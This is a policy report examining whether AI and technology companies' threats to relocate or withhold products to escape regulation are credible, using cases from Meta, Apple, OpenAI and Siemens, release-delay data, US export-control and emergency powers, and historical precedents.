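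Location was clearly part of the bargain. The agreement's opening pages mention thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to California's economy, and its first clause describes OpenAI as "now able to expand its footprint" there. This is better evidence than exists for most relocation threats. Still, an attorney general would welcome such a promise even without a threat to leave, and the agreement doesn't show whether Bonta dropped any demand to get it.

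### Meta's multimodal models

Meta announced in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal Llama model in the EU. Multimodal models handle images, audio and video as well as text. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), the company blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" and said it would withhold later multimodal models too.

The law was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. In May 2024 Meta announced that it would train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It said it had briefed regulators months earlier, received little feedback, and sent European users more than 2 billion notifications with a way to opt out. In June it was ordered to pause the training in Europe, and a couple of weeks later privacy regulators across the region sent it dozens of questions.

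Meta's complaint was therefore more about how long regulators took to explain the law than about what it required. The United Kingdom has a nearly identical privacy law, but Meta planned to release the model there because it saw less uncertainty. If that was the real reason, clearer answers from European regulators might have brought the model to the EU without a change in the law.

The dispute over European data may not fully explain why Meta withheld its multimodal model from the EU. Meta said it needed the data so that its products would reflect the region's language and culture, but it could still have released a model trained without the data in Europe, even if that model worked less well there. Meta released a larger text-only model in the EU during the same dispute. Withholding the multimodal model also put pressure on regulators, because European businesses couldn't use a model that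 Meta offered to others under an open licence.

Meta had little revenue to lose by withholding the model because it gave its Llama models away. It stood to lose some business from products that used them, such as its smart glasses. Its AI assistant was also not going to launch in the EU at first, according to The Decoder's *Meta's future open-source AI models won't launch in the EU for now*. But Meta had no European subscribers to refund, whereas OpenAI would have had some if it had closed ChatGPT there. This makes a threat to withhold a free product easier to believe.

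Meta kept its word for some time. The licences for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, and Llama 4, released in April 2025, barred people and companies based in the EU from using the multimodal models. Meta's AI assistant reached the EU in March 2025, initially with text features only.

### Apple's AI features

Apple has twice delayed AI features in Europe, both times blaming the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest digital platforms. Among other things, the law requires Apple to let rival services use the iPhone features that its own services use.

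The first delay affected Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that Apple announced in June 2024. The features reached European iPhones about nine months later, in March 2025, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI, new Apple Intelligence not coming to EU right away*.

The second case began on June 8, 2026, when Apple presented a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, called Siri AI. Apple said in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that it would not offer the assistant on iPhones or iPads in the EU that year. It hoped to do so "eventually" but had no timeline. EU users would get Siri AI on Macs and Vision Pro but not on Apple Watch, because the watch version needs an iPhone that has it.

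The list of devices is good evidence that the law affected Apple's decision. The European Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the DMA, but not the Mac's. If Siri AI had not been ready for European languages or customers, Apple would have had no obvious reason to release it on the Mac but not on the iPhone and iPad.

Apple cited security, saying regulators would have required it to give any company's assistant nearly unlimited access to a phone, including the power to read messages and make purchases. The concern is fair, since researchers have shown that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Apple proposed an intermediary program that would let other assistants use the same features safely. It wanted to launch Siri AI first and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months.

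Apple says the Commission rejected this and every other proposal. Apple's plan would have given Siri AI a head start of up to 18 months over rival assistants, the kind of advantage the DMA is meant to prevent. Apple may have had both a sincere concern about security and a commercial reason to keep competitors out.

The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026) points out that Apple gave no date this time. The first delay ended within a year, so the Commission has reason to expect that the second will end too, and Apple has reason to think it can wait again without losing much.

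### How often do models reach Europe late?

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Its researchers compared each US release with those in the EU and the UK and used public sources to judge the reason for any difference.

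| Finding | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that came late or never | 11% | 7% |
| The same for Meta's releases | about 26% | about 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model of the time | 71 days | none |

The 71 days were for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, but European developers could build on the model from the same day as Americans. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. Anthropic did pull two models, Fable and Mythos, but because of US export controls.

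The researchers found 68 delays and non-releases and tentatively attributed 56 of them (82%) mainly to regulation. Nine had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The researchers seem to have counted a model twice if it came late to both markets, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 67.

Companies hold back models because of regulation, but *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was data protection law and that researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. The second finding is limited because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period studied and weren't yet enforceable. The dataset also omits Apple, and public explanations for a delay will often come from the company itself.

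The difference between the EU and the UK supports Meta's complaint about uncertainty. The two have broadly similar privacy laws, but the researchers think EU regulators enforced theirs more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. They suggest that delays may have become rarer because regulators eventually explained this, or because developers became more commercial and so had more to lose by skipping a market. If the second explanation is right, threats to withdraw are becoming less credible as the companies earn more in Europe.

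### Threats about investment

Siemens, a German industrial group, builds AI into factory equipment and software but is not a frontier developer. In 2026 its chief executive, Roland Busch, warned that the company might move more of its AI spending to the United States and China if the EU didn't change its rules. Techzine reports that Siemens had set aside about €1 billion for industrial AI and expected to spend a substantial part of it outside Europe.

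Busch argued that EU rules treat factory machines too much like consumer products, and data from those machines too much like personal data. Machinery makers already have to manage the risks of autonomous systems under separate legislation, so the complaint about duplication is reasonable. By then the Commission had proposed postponing some of the duties for high-risk systems, which Busch considered too little. The postponement became law in July.

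The €1 billion budget gives Busch's warning weight, but Siemens sells all over the world and would spend part of that money abroad under any rules. The warning doesn't establish how much Siemens would have spent in Europe without the rules, so it can't show how much they changed.

On April 9, 2026, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a data center project it had announced in September 2025 with Nvidia and the data center company Nscale. They had planned to install 8,000 AI chips in north-east England and perhaps 31,000 later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). OpenAI said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026).

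According to The Next Web, the regulation in question was copyright law as it applies to AI. How much it mattered is hard to tell. Industrial electricity is expensive in Britain, and a data center uses a lot of it. Bloomberg also reports that OpenAI was cutting its spending plans before selling shares to the public. That would be a reason to pause expensive projects anyway, and blaming local conditions sounds better to investors than admitting to having planned too much.

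Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow science minister, used OpenAI's pause of its UK Stargate project to attack the Labour government, and said the company had reasons to "walk away". The government replied that it was still working with OpenAI and others to increase Britain's computing capacity, according to The National's *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs* (2026). It didn't announce a change to copyright law in that reply.

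Anthropic warned in 2025 that energy shortages could force American AI developers overseas. Unlike the companies behind the other warnings, it was asking the government for help with the power supply, not resisting a rule. Its warning was a forecast about the industry, like OpenAI's letter about SB 1047, rather than a threat by one company. It does not belong in a count of threats to escape regulation.

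Some scholars doubt that regulation drives investment away. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. Meta's experience fits his point about uncertainty. But Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, which one review he cites found generally had small effects on competitiveness. Training runs are much easier to move than steelworks, so that finding may not apply to AI.

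### Why surveys of firms that "may relocate" are weak evidence

Trade groups and consultants sometimes ask companies whether a proposed law might make them relocate. A company can say yes without committing to anything, and has a reason to say yes if it dislikes the law. The companies that dislike the law most are also the most likely to answer.

The results are hard to use because a company that sees a 1% chance of moving and one that has signed a lease abroad can both truthfully answer that they "may relocate". Companies may also use "relocate" to mean moving their legal seat, moving a small research team or building their next data center abroad.

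Suppose 40 of 100 companies say they may relocate, and each of the 40 has a 5% chance of doing so (these numbers are invented). The headline would be that 40% of companies may leave, but the expected number of departures is two. Even those two might have left anyway for lower taxes or cheaper electricity, so a survey would also need to estimate how many would move without the law.

Altman could truthfully have ticked the box for the EU in May 2023, and the OpenAI executives who reportedly discussed leaving California could have done the same, but the company stayed in both places. It would be better to ask companies what they had already spent on a move, and to survey them again a year or two after the law took effect. Records of what companies did, like the 375 model releases, avoid most of these problems but also leave the motive uncertain.

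### Grading the cases

The table grades each case as a statement, a plan or an act. No case counts as a plan, although Siemens comes close.

| Case | Condition or law blamed | What followed | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, EU, 2023 | Inability to meet the AI Act's high-risk duties | Altman reversed himself in two days; the EU dropped the default high-risk label; OpenAI stayed | Statement |
| OpenAI, California, 2025 | The state blocking its restructuring under charity law | OpenAI denied any plan to leave; the attorney general accepted the restructuring with conditions; OpenAI promised to stay | Reported discussion, weaker than a statement |
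| Meta, EU, 2024 | Uncertainty about privacy law (GDPR) | Meta withheld multimodal Llama models, including Llama 4 in 2025 | Act: market withdrawal of some products |
| Apple, EU, 2024 | Competition law (DMA) | The features arrived in March 2025 | Act: delay |
| Apple, EU, 2026 | Competition law (DMA) | By Apple's account, the Commission rejected its proposals; Apple withheld Siri AI from iPhones and iPads and gave no date | Act: partial market withdrawal |
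| Siemens, EU, 2026 | Rules on industrial AI and data | The EU postponed some duties, as the Commission had already proposed | Statement, with a budget behind it |
| OpenAI, UK, 2026 | Energy costs and copyright law | OpenAI paused its data center project; the government kept negotiating | Act: paused investment, with several possible causes |
| Anthropic, US, 2025 | Energy shortages, not a rule | Anthropic stayed | Statement, and a request for help |

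## Could a leading AI developer move its work out of the United States?

A leading AI developer probably couldn't move all its work out of the United States if the federal government wanted to stop it. The president has powers over exports and foreign transactions that cover most of what the company would need to take. Opening the next data center or research office abroad is much easier, and several companies are doing so. A company can also move from California to Texas without federal permission, but most of the rules on AI models would still apply to it.

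### What the company would have to take

The most detailed argument that a leading developer couldn't leave is *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, published by the AI safety group Redwood Research in February 2026. It concerns a company that wants to escape the American government's power. Moving its head office to Toronto wouldn't achieve that if the company still rented its computing from Amazon or Google. To become independent, it would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its model weights, the billions of numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

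The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Commerce Department's export controls, cover advanced AI chips, so the government could use them to stop a developer from moving its chips abroad. Taking a controlled item out of the country counts as an export even if the owner doesn't sell it, so a company that flew chips to its own building in Canada would be exporting them. The president can widen these controls without asking Congress, and the government can impose new restrictions without first publishing a general rule. In 2022, for example, the Commerce Department told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its best AI chips to China.

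Redwood Research points to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) as a way to stop a company from moving its money and model weights abroad. This 1977 law lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, once he has declared an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Even a company that left its chips behind would almost certainly have to deal with foreign landlords or banks, so the president could freeze its funds and forbid it to transfer the weights. Breaking either set of rules can lead to prison.

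Staff are the hardest to stop, because neither law prevents an American engineer from taking a job in Paris. But the EAR also limit what a company can share with foreign staff inside the United States. They treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"), although they exempt permanent residents. If the government controlled a company's training methods, the company couldn't avoid the rules by teaching those methods to a French engineer in San Francisco who then went home. It might need a licence to let that engineer see them at all. An export order in June 2026 similarly barred even Anthropic's own foreign staff from using two of its models, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

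### Leaving in secret, or with nothing

Redwood Research thinks it would be nearly impossible for a company to leave before the government noticed. Smugglers often move AI chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier developer would need to move millions. Most of those chips sit in large data centers that officials could easily watch. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the plan. Any bank, cloud provider or shipping company that helped would also be breaking the law, so the developer would have to do almost everything alone.

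A developer could instead abandon its assets and start again abroad with whichever staff were willing to come. Redwood Research expects that the company would lose its competitive position unless it was already far ahead of everyone else. The staff probably could not catch up using only what they remembered. If they had secretly copied the weights, they would have a very capable model without having done a long training run, which would look suspicious.

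Even a company that got its model weights out of the country would need new chips and a bank. The United States could pressure chipmakers not to supply it by threatening to cut off their access to American equipment and software. It used export rules in a similar way against the Chinese company Huawei. Almost every large international bank also wants to do business in America and would be reluctant to handle the payroll of a company under sanctions. These two obstacles make the argument convincing even for readers who doubt that the government could stop someone from taking the weights abroad on a hard drive.

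### Where the computing power is

Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo Institute for economic research, said in June 2026 that the United States controlled 75% of the world's AI infrastructure, China 15% and Europe less than 5%, DW reports. These shares are based on control rather than location, so an American company's data center in Ireland could count as American.

Anthropic is the easiest developer to examine because it had to describe its business to investors before selling shares to the public. Most of its data centers are in the United States, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*. The table shows some of its computing contracts. The Amazon and SpaceXAI figures come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and the total comes from Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus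 by the head-spinning numbers*. The Kentucky lease and the debt on the Google chips come from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The reported locations of those chips come from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor site's reconstruction of the filing.

| Contract | Size | Period or place |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity | Into 2029 |
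| TeraWulf | About 401 megawatts | 20-year lease in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028 |
| Leased Google chips | About $35 billion of debt | Reportedly New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana |
| All long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing | $900.9 billion | About half due through 2030 |

The total is 27 times Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which was $33 billion. It gives an idea of the scale of a move but isn't an estimate of the cost, because some of the sites may already be abroad and a company that left could cancel some contracts. The company would have to buy much of this capacity again, and might still owe money under the original contracts.

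Anthropic's earlier agreement with SpaceX allowed either side to cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors, though Anthropic has since signed new and amended contracts. Such a clause makes it cheaper for a developer to leave, but it would also let a supplier under pressure from the U.S. government drop the developer within three months.

The individual sites are also very large. Amazon is building a campus, Project Rainier, that will draw 2.2 gigawatts, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. About a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips were coming online there for Anthropic in early 2026, according to *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, Anton Leicht's essay on whether America's allies could attract a leading developer.

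### Where the staff are

Researchers are easier to spread around the world than chips. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's most advanced models, has its head office in London. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding there and taking record amounts of office space, according to *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026).

Other foreign offices may have little to do with research. In September 2025 Anthropic was building up an office in Japan and planned to hire managers for India, South Korea, Singapore, and Australia and New Zealand. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that it was unclear what the offices in those other countries would do. Country managers usually sell products or deal with local customers, and a sales team doesn't have the skills to train a model.

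Anthropic's total workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by September 30, 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. How quickly a foreign office could take over is limited by how many of the people who could manage a large training run already live abroad, but reliable counts of research staff by country are hard to find, both for Anthropic and for its competitors. DeepMind does frontier research from a foreign office, but with the money and computing power of an American parent.

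### Could Europe attract a frontier developer?

Leicht wrote his essay a week after the Pentagon said it would label Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models. Some Europeans were suggesting that the company might move to Europe. He thought they were treating it as an ordinary software firm whose engineers might prefer Paris to San Francisco. In his view, a frontier developer needs computing power and access to investors to stay competitive over the next year or two.

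He compared Anthropic's million Trainium2 chips with about 57,000 AI chips in the EU's network of public supercomputers. The comparison is a bit unfair to Europe, because it leaves out private European data centers and because a Trainium2 chip is less powerful than the best Nvidia chips. But new European sites wouldn't close the gap soon. The most ambitious, a one-gigawatt project in France, had reached only a preliminary agreement, and the EU's planned "AI Gigafactories" would not open before 2028.

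The United States also has much more investment capital than Europe. A commenter in the discussion of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* cited figures from the data company Crunchbase that put 2025 venture capital investment at $340 billion in the United States and $58 billion in Europe. Leicht added that Anthropic wanted to go public before OpenAI and would lose its place if it moved to a European exchange.

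Anthropic no longer has to worry about spoiling its public offering, which is now complete. It applied to list on Nasdaq in October 2026 (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), and the offering raised more money than any before it, according to Delo's *ZDA privabljajo številne najboljše evropske podjetnike*. But Anthropic has $900.9 billion of commitments and will probably need investors again, and its shares now trade on an American exchange.

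Leicht also argued that a public invitation would do harm, because Anthropic would gain no leverage from an offer it couldn't accept and would have to reject it loudly to avoid looking disloyal. Austria made such an invitation anyway in June 2026, after the export order cut Europeans off from Anthropic's best models. It urged the EU to explore hosting the company, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to the European Commission that Anthropic "would not be constrained in Europe; it would be set free".

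The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* described the plan as unrealistic, partly because President Trump would probably retaliate and partly because it considers Anthropic deeply patriotic. It said Europe has some leverage because American developers count on European revenue to help pay for training and data centers. That gives Europe some influence over how these companies treat European customers, but they can earn the revenue without moving.

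Moving to Europe would also be an odd way to avoid strict regulation. Leicht thinks Europe would have to exempt developers from parts of its copyright and data protection law before they could train models there as freely as in the United States.

### What a court might stop

Redwood Research is confident that the president's powers are sufficient, but a company could challenge them in several ways. The emergency act requires a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and a company could argue that its own departure is a domestic matter. Redwood Research expects the act to cover advanced AI leaving American control, because the government and courts have interpreted this requirement broadly. Judges have also been reluctant to reject a president's claim that an emergency exists.

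The act doesn't let the president block "informational materials", an exemption Congress added in 1988 to protect things like books and films from sanctions. The exemption helped defeat Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020, when federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania found that it probably covered the videos shared on the app. A developer could argue that a file of weights is information too. This might work, although people use weights to run a machine rather than to learn what is in them. The exemption also leaves out material that the government already controls for national security reasons, so a cautious president could put the weights under export control first.

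Free speech is another possible defence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about the encryption controls of the 1990s, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People can't read model weights that way. A company also isn't publishing anything when it moves secret weights between its own servers, so the defence would suit a developer that releases its models openly much better than it would suit OpenAI or Anthropic. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing a sale of TikTok despite free-speech objections, accepting the government's national security reasons.

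The most recent setback for emergency powers came in February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled that the act doesn't authorise tariffs. Redwood Research thinks this changes little, because tariffs are taxes and a ban on moving would be an outright restriction. The act supports this view, since it lists blocking and prohibiting transactions among the president's powers but doesn't mention tariffs. Still, the ruling gives companies some reason to hope the court would stop a president who read the act too broadly.

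Even a company with a sound legal case might fail before it won. Importers waited about ten months for the ruling on Trump's broadest tariffs, which he announced in April 2025. An AI company with frozen accounts would owe a single supplier more than $3 billion a month while it waited. None of these defences would help it ship chips either, because the 2018 law behind the EAR shields most export decisions from the usual lawsuits against federal agencies, although a company could still argue that a decision was unconstitutional.

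One commenter on *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* doubted that moving a company's intellectual property abroad would be illegal, since the government didn't seem to restrict exports of AI weights. That was probably right at the time. A January 2025 rule would have restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The June 2026 order later showed how quickly the government could put a particular model under export control.

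The other objection was that a company could move to Europe and keep using American data centers. That would work only as long as the U.S. government allowed it, and Leicht thinks the government could easily restrict remote access as well as chip shipments. He also noted that, when he wrote, the government had not stopped even Chinese companies from using American chips remotely.

### Moving a little at a time

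The possibility of a gradual move is the best reason to doubt Redwood Research's conclusion. Another commenter argued that over more than two years, what matters is where companies install new hardware, not where today's hardware is. A developer that built every new site abroad could eventually have most of its computing power outside the United States without shipping any of its existing chips. The contracts in the table would slow this, since some run well into the 2030s.

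Leicht wants America's allies to encourage a modest version of this, in which they host a sizeable minority of American developers' computing and business. Governments could offer contracts, low taxes, fast permits for data centers and power plants, and investment from pension funds. He suggests starting with Canada and Europe, ideally including the United Kingdom, and reassuring Washington throughout.

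Companies have begun to move some data center construction abroad for a different reason, Americans' growing opposition to data centers. Sunnucks reports in *Data center diaspora* that Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced a $15 billion data center push in Malaysia the day after the Democrats' victory in November 2026. Goldman Sachs estimated that moratoriums could delay as many as 45% of planned American sites. Anthropic told investors that it was expanding its data centers abroad to depend less on the United States.

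Stanislav Kazanov, who works for the software company Innowise, told Sunnucks that data centers used for training were more likely to go abroad than those serving American users, which have to be near the people they serve. He named Malaysia, India, Canada and Mexico as possible hosts. Arnold Platz, who runs an AI recycling firm in Hungary, added the Gulf states and the Nordic countries, and also recommended Hungary and Poland. Platz called the trend "diversification, not an exodus", because the capital, chips and customers remain in America.

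A foreign data center doesn't free a company from American law. The Export Administration Regulations can restrict what happens to American chips after they leave the country, and Congress can regulate an American parent company's behaviour abroad, as it did with the CLOUD Act. A foreign subsidiary would become independent only if the parent sold it or otherwise gave up control. That would be a large transaction with a foreign buyer or owner, which the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block.

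Moving work abroad also gives another government power over the company. Leicht wants data centers in allied countries partly because a host government could switch one off if the developer broke a contract to supply AI there. Developers might accept that risk to avoid depending on a single government, but they would have to satisfy more governments.

Redwood Research expects even a gradual departure to provoke a strong reaction. The Biden administration wrote a rule, since withdrawn, that would have required companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States, and a later administration could bring it back. But so far, companies have announced their foreign plans openly. The government may not mind as long as most of the computing power stays at home, and it would be hard to tell when a series of ordinary building projects had become an exit.

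Redwood Research also concludes that AI companies can't gain leverage by threatening to relocate. This seems right about threats to move the whole company abroad. But a company can still threaten to build its next $15 billion data center in Malaysia, and officials who want the jobs and tax revenue have reason to take that threat seriously.

### Would Washington block a move to an ally?

A president with the legal power to stop a company from leaving might choose not to use it. Redwood Research thinks the reaction to a frontier developer's departure would resemble the reaction if Lockheed Martin, the largest American defense contractor, announced a move to Canada. Officials in both parties regard leadership in AI as a matter of national security. The government has previously threatened allies to make them enforce chip controls against China, and has used sanctions to make European companies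 comply with its Iran policy.

Critics of the argument doubted that the administration would stop an American company from moving to an ally if it allows Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China. Redwood Research's author conceded that the chip sales were weak evidence of a more permissive government but thought the cases were different, because Nvidia's profits and jobs stay in America when it sells a chip. The government can also stop the sales later, but it can't easily make a company that has left come back.

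The US government probably wouldn't let Anthropic move to Britain, since it has already refused to let British customers use the company's models. In June 2026, the United Kingdom asked for an exemption from the US export order on those models, and the administration refused, according to DW. More than 170 technology executives also criticised the order in an open letter that month.

But punishing one of America's most valuable companies would harm the country more than refusing an ally access to a product. Freezing Anthropic's funds would now hurt American shareholders and every business that relies on its models. Redwood Research suggests milder measures, such as prosecuting only the company's leaders and cutting off particular American services. An ally could also retaliate. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines used to produce the most advanced chips, and Leicht counts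 such bottlenecks among the things allies can offer or withhold.

The government would have another reason to stop a company from leaving if the company wanted to escape strict safety rules. A rule meant to prevent a catastrophe would achieve little if the developer could take the dangerous model to another country. The threat to relocate is therefore least credible against the strictest controls, even though a company would most want to escape those.

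Some commenters doubted that a company would have anywhere to go. One thought only three blocs, including the United States, were strong enough to resist American pressure. The author replied that a company close to human-level AI might make a country like Canada more independent, and suggested Saudi Arabia as another possible host. The commenter answered that the company would have to leave before it had such a system, because the American government could seize its servers once it did.

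### Moving to another state

None of these federal powers prevents a company from moving from California to Texas. California can't impose its own export controls either, because the Constitution leaves trade between the states to Congress. Tesla moved its head office from California to Texas in 2021 and changed its state of incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

Anthropic could easily move its headquarters on paper. Its legal seat is already in Delaware, and Mint found that the San Francisco address Anthropic gives for its main offices is a mail drop. Its seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Moving the researchers would be harder. AI companies pay Bay Area salaries and rents because many of the people they want to hire live there. California also doesn't enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor, so an engineer who refused to relocate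 could immediately take a job at OpenAI. Tesla kept a large engineering office in Palo Alto after it moved its headquarters to Austin.

A developer that moved from California to Texas would remain under federal law, including export controls and any future licensing scheme. New York's RAISE Act covers developers based in California and would still cover them in Texas. California could keep regulating what companies sell to Californians. OpenAI is also bound by its promise to California's attorney general to keep its headquarters in the state.

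Moving to another state helps most with rules that apply to a place, such as local taxes, building permits and bans on new data centers. Kazanov told Sunnucks that 26% of the new AI data center capacity planned in the United States was in states whose newly elected governors intended an immediate halt. He expects developers to try friendlier states, federal land and sites with their own power supply before they go abroad. A governor who wants to stop data centers therefore has more reason to take a threat to build elsewhere seriously than one who wants developers to publish safety plans.

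## When have strict rules driven technology companies abroad?

Strict rules have seldom driven an established company out of its home country. They have more often changed where companies build new plants, or led them to withdraw a product or stop operating in a city. In the four technology cases below, only Manus, a Chinese start-up with about 120 employees, moved its head office abroad. The Chinese government later undid the company's sale to an American buyer.

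### Factories and pollution rules

Most of the evidence on whether strict rules drive companies abroad comes from factories. The "pollution haven" hypothesis is that polluting industries move to countries with laxer environmental rules when their own country tightens its rules. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezlepretre and Sato, 2017) reviewed the research and found that such rules can reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run and affect where firms put their plants. These effects were small compared with general trends in production, and they fell mainly on industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. The review also found that the rules led firms to invent cleaner technology, but the benefits didn't seem to cover the cost of complying.

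The effect on new plants can be much larger. Under the US Clean Air Act, polluting plants face stricter rules in counties that miss federal air standards, so economists can compare those counties with the rest. Becker and Henderson (2000) found that the stricter rules cut the number of new plants in polluting industries by 26% to 45%. Greenstone (2002) estimated that over 15 years the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs relative to the others, though some of that work moved to another American county. Fewer firms went abroad, but Hanna (2010) found that the law led the multinationals it affected to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%.

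*Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) suggests a reason the average effect is so small. It found that the industries with the highest pollution costs tend to be the hardest to move, and that environmental rules had more effect on industries that could move easily.

The OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* reports that Europe's carbon market cut emissions by 10% between 2005 and 2012, with economic effects that were either insignificant or positive. But permits were cheap for much of that period, and governments gave most of them away, so the result is weak evidence of what an expensive rule would do.

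### Why governments may compete to be lenient

Even if few companies move, governments may weaken their rules to attract or keep them. Economists call this a race to the bottom. In an invented example, two countries each host one AI developer worth $5 billion a year to them, and each values a safety rule at $2 billion. If both keep the rule, each gets $7 billion. If only one drops it and both developers move there, that country gets $10 billion and the other gets $2 billion. If both drop it, each gets $5 billion. Each country gains by dropping the rule whatever the other does, but if both drop it, both are worse off than if they had kept it.

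The race only starts if developers can move cheaply and the rule applies where they work, not where they sell.

Lancieri and colleagues cite Ireland as an example of how a company can encourage such a race. Ireland presented itself as a low-tax, lightly regulated base inside the EU, and technology companies brought well-paid jobs and exports. That gave Ireland more reason to please them, while other EU countries bore some of the costs. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then offered similar incentives. In effect, the companies shared their savings with their host countries. Lancieri and colleagues consider this a form of regulatory capture.

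Governments could stop this by applying their laws abroad, but only occasionally do. If every country did, companies would face conflicting duties and might have to build a different product for each market, making the products worse or more expensive. The article describes four possible outcomes: separate national rules, common rules agreed between governments, one large market's rules spreading to the rest, or a fragmented world in which each country insists on its own rules regardless of the consequences. It predicts fragmentation for AI, with occasional cooperation between allies. It also warns that companies may play governments off against each other, and cites the campaigns against AI safety and privacy laws as signs of this.

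### American encryption controls in the 1990s

Until the end of 1996, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. In practice they could freely export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 56-bit key, the American standard at the time, was 65,536 times harder to guess. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours, using about 250 workstations.

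American companies kept their head offices at home and looked for foreigners to do the work the law restricted. In 1996 RSA Data Security, a Californian encryption company, turned to Japan, where the telephone company NTT was making chips with much stronger encryption than RSA could export. In 1999 RSA opened an Australian subsidiary around two local programmers who had written their own encryption software. The computer maker Sun Microsystems announced in 1997 that it would sell encryption software written by Elvis+, a Russian company in which it owned a small stake.

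These arrangements were awkward because the controls also covered technical help, so RSA's and Sun's American engineers could not simply teach the foreign teams what they knew. The Commerce Department's inquiry into whether Sun had helped Elvis+ delayed the sales. Companies could move the writing of software whose underlying methods were already public, which a few good programmers could do almost anywhere.

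In its 1996 report *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, examined US export controls on encryption. It could not measure lost exports precisely but thought they came to at least a few hundred million dollars a year. It also found that the controls weakened security inside the United States, because companies didn't want to maintain products with strong encryption for Americans and weak encryption for everyone else. The council recommended relaxing the controls gradually, starting with 56-bit products, but not abolishing them.

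In January 2000 the government let companies export encryption of any strength to most private customers after a single review. The moves abroad probably helped change its mind, mainly by showing that foreigners could get strong encryption anyway. A 1999 study from George Washington University showed this more thoroughly, counting 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. But the industry had also lobbied for years, more than half of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to loosen the controls, and a federal appeals court panel had ruled against the controls on free-speech grounds. Given this domestic pressure, the rules might well have changed even if RSA and Sun had never gone abroad.

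### Uber and Lyft leave Austin

In December 2015 the city council of Austin, Texas, voted to require fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers. Uber and Lyft backed a referendum to replace the rule and spent more than $8 million on the campaign, but 56% of voters rejected the proposal in May 2016. Both companies stopped service in the city two days later, as they had warned.

Uber and Lyft could not move their Austin business elsewhere, because its drivers and passengers were all in the city. Each company switched off its app there and lost about a year of business in one mid-sized city, which was a small part of its revenue. Smaller competitors such as the non-profit RideAustin took their place.

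Uber and Lyft said fingerprinting was slow and discouraged part-time drivers. That may be true, but Uber accepted fingerprint checks in New York, a much bigger market. In Houston, which also required fingerprints, Lyft left in 2014 while Uber stayed, despite threatening to leave. It seems the companies could comply but didn't always think a city was worth the effort.

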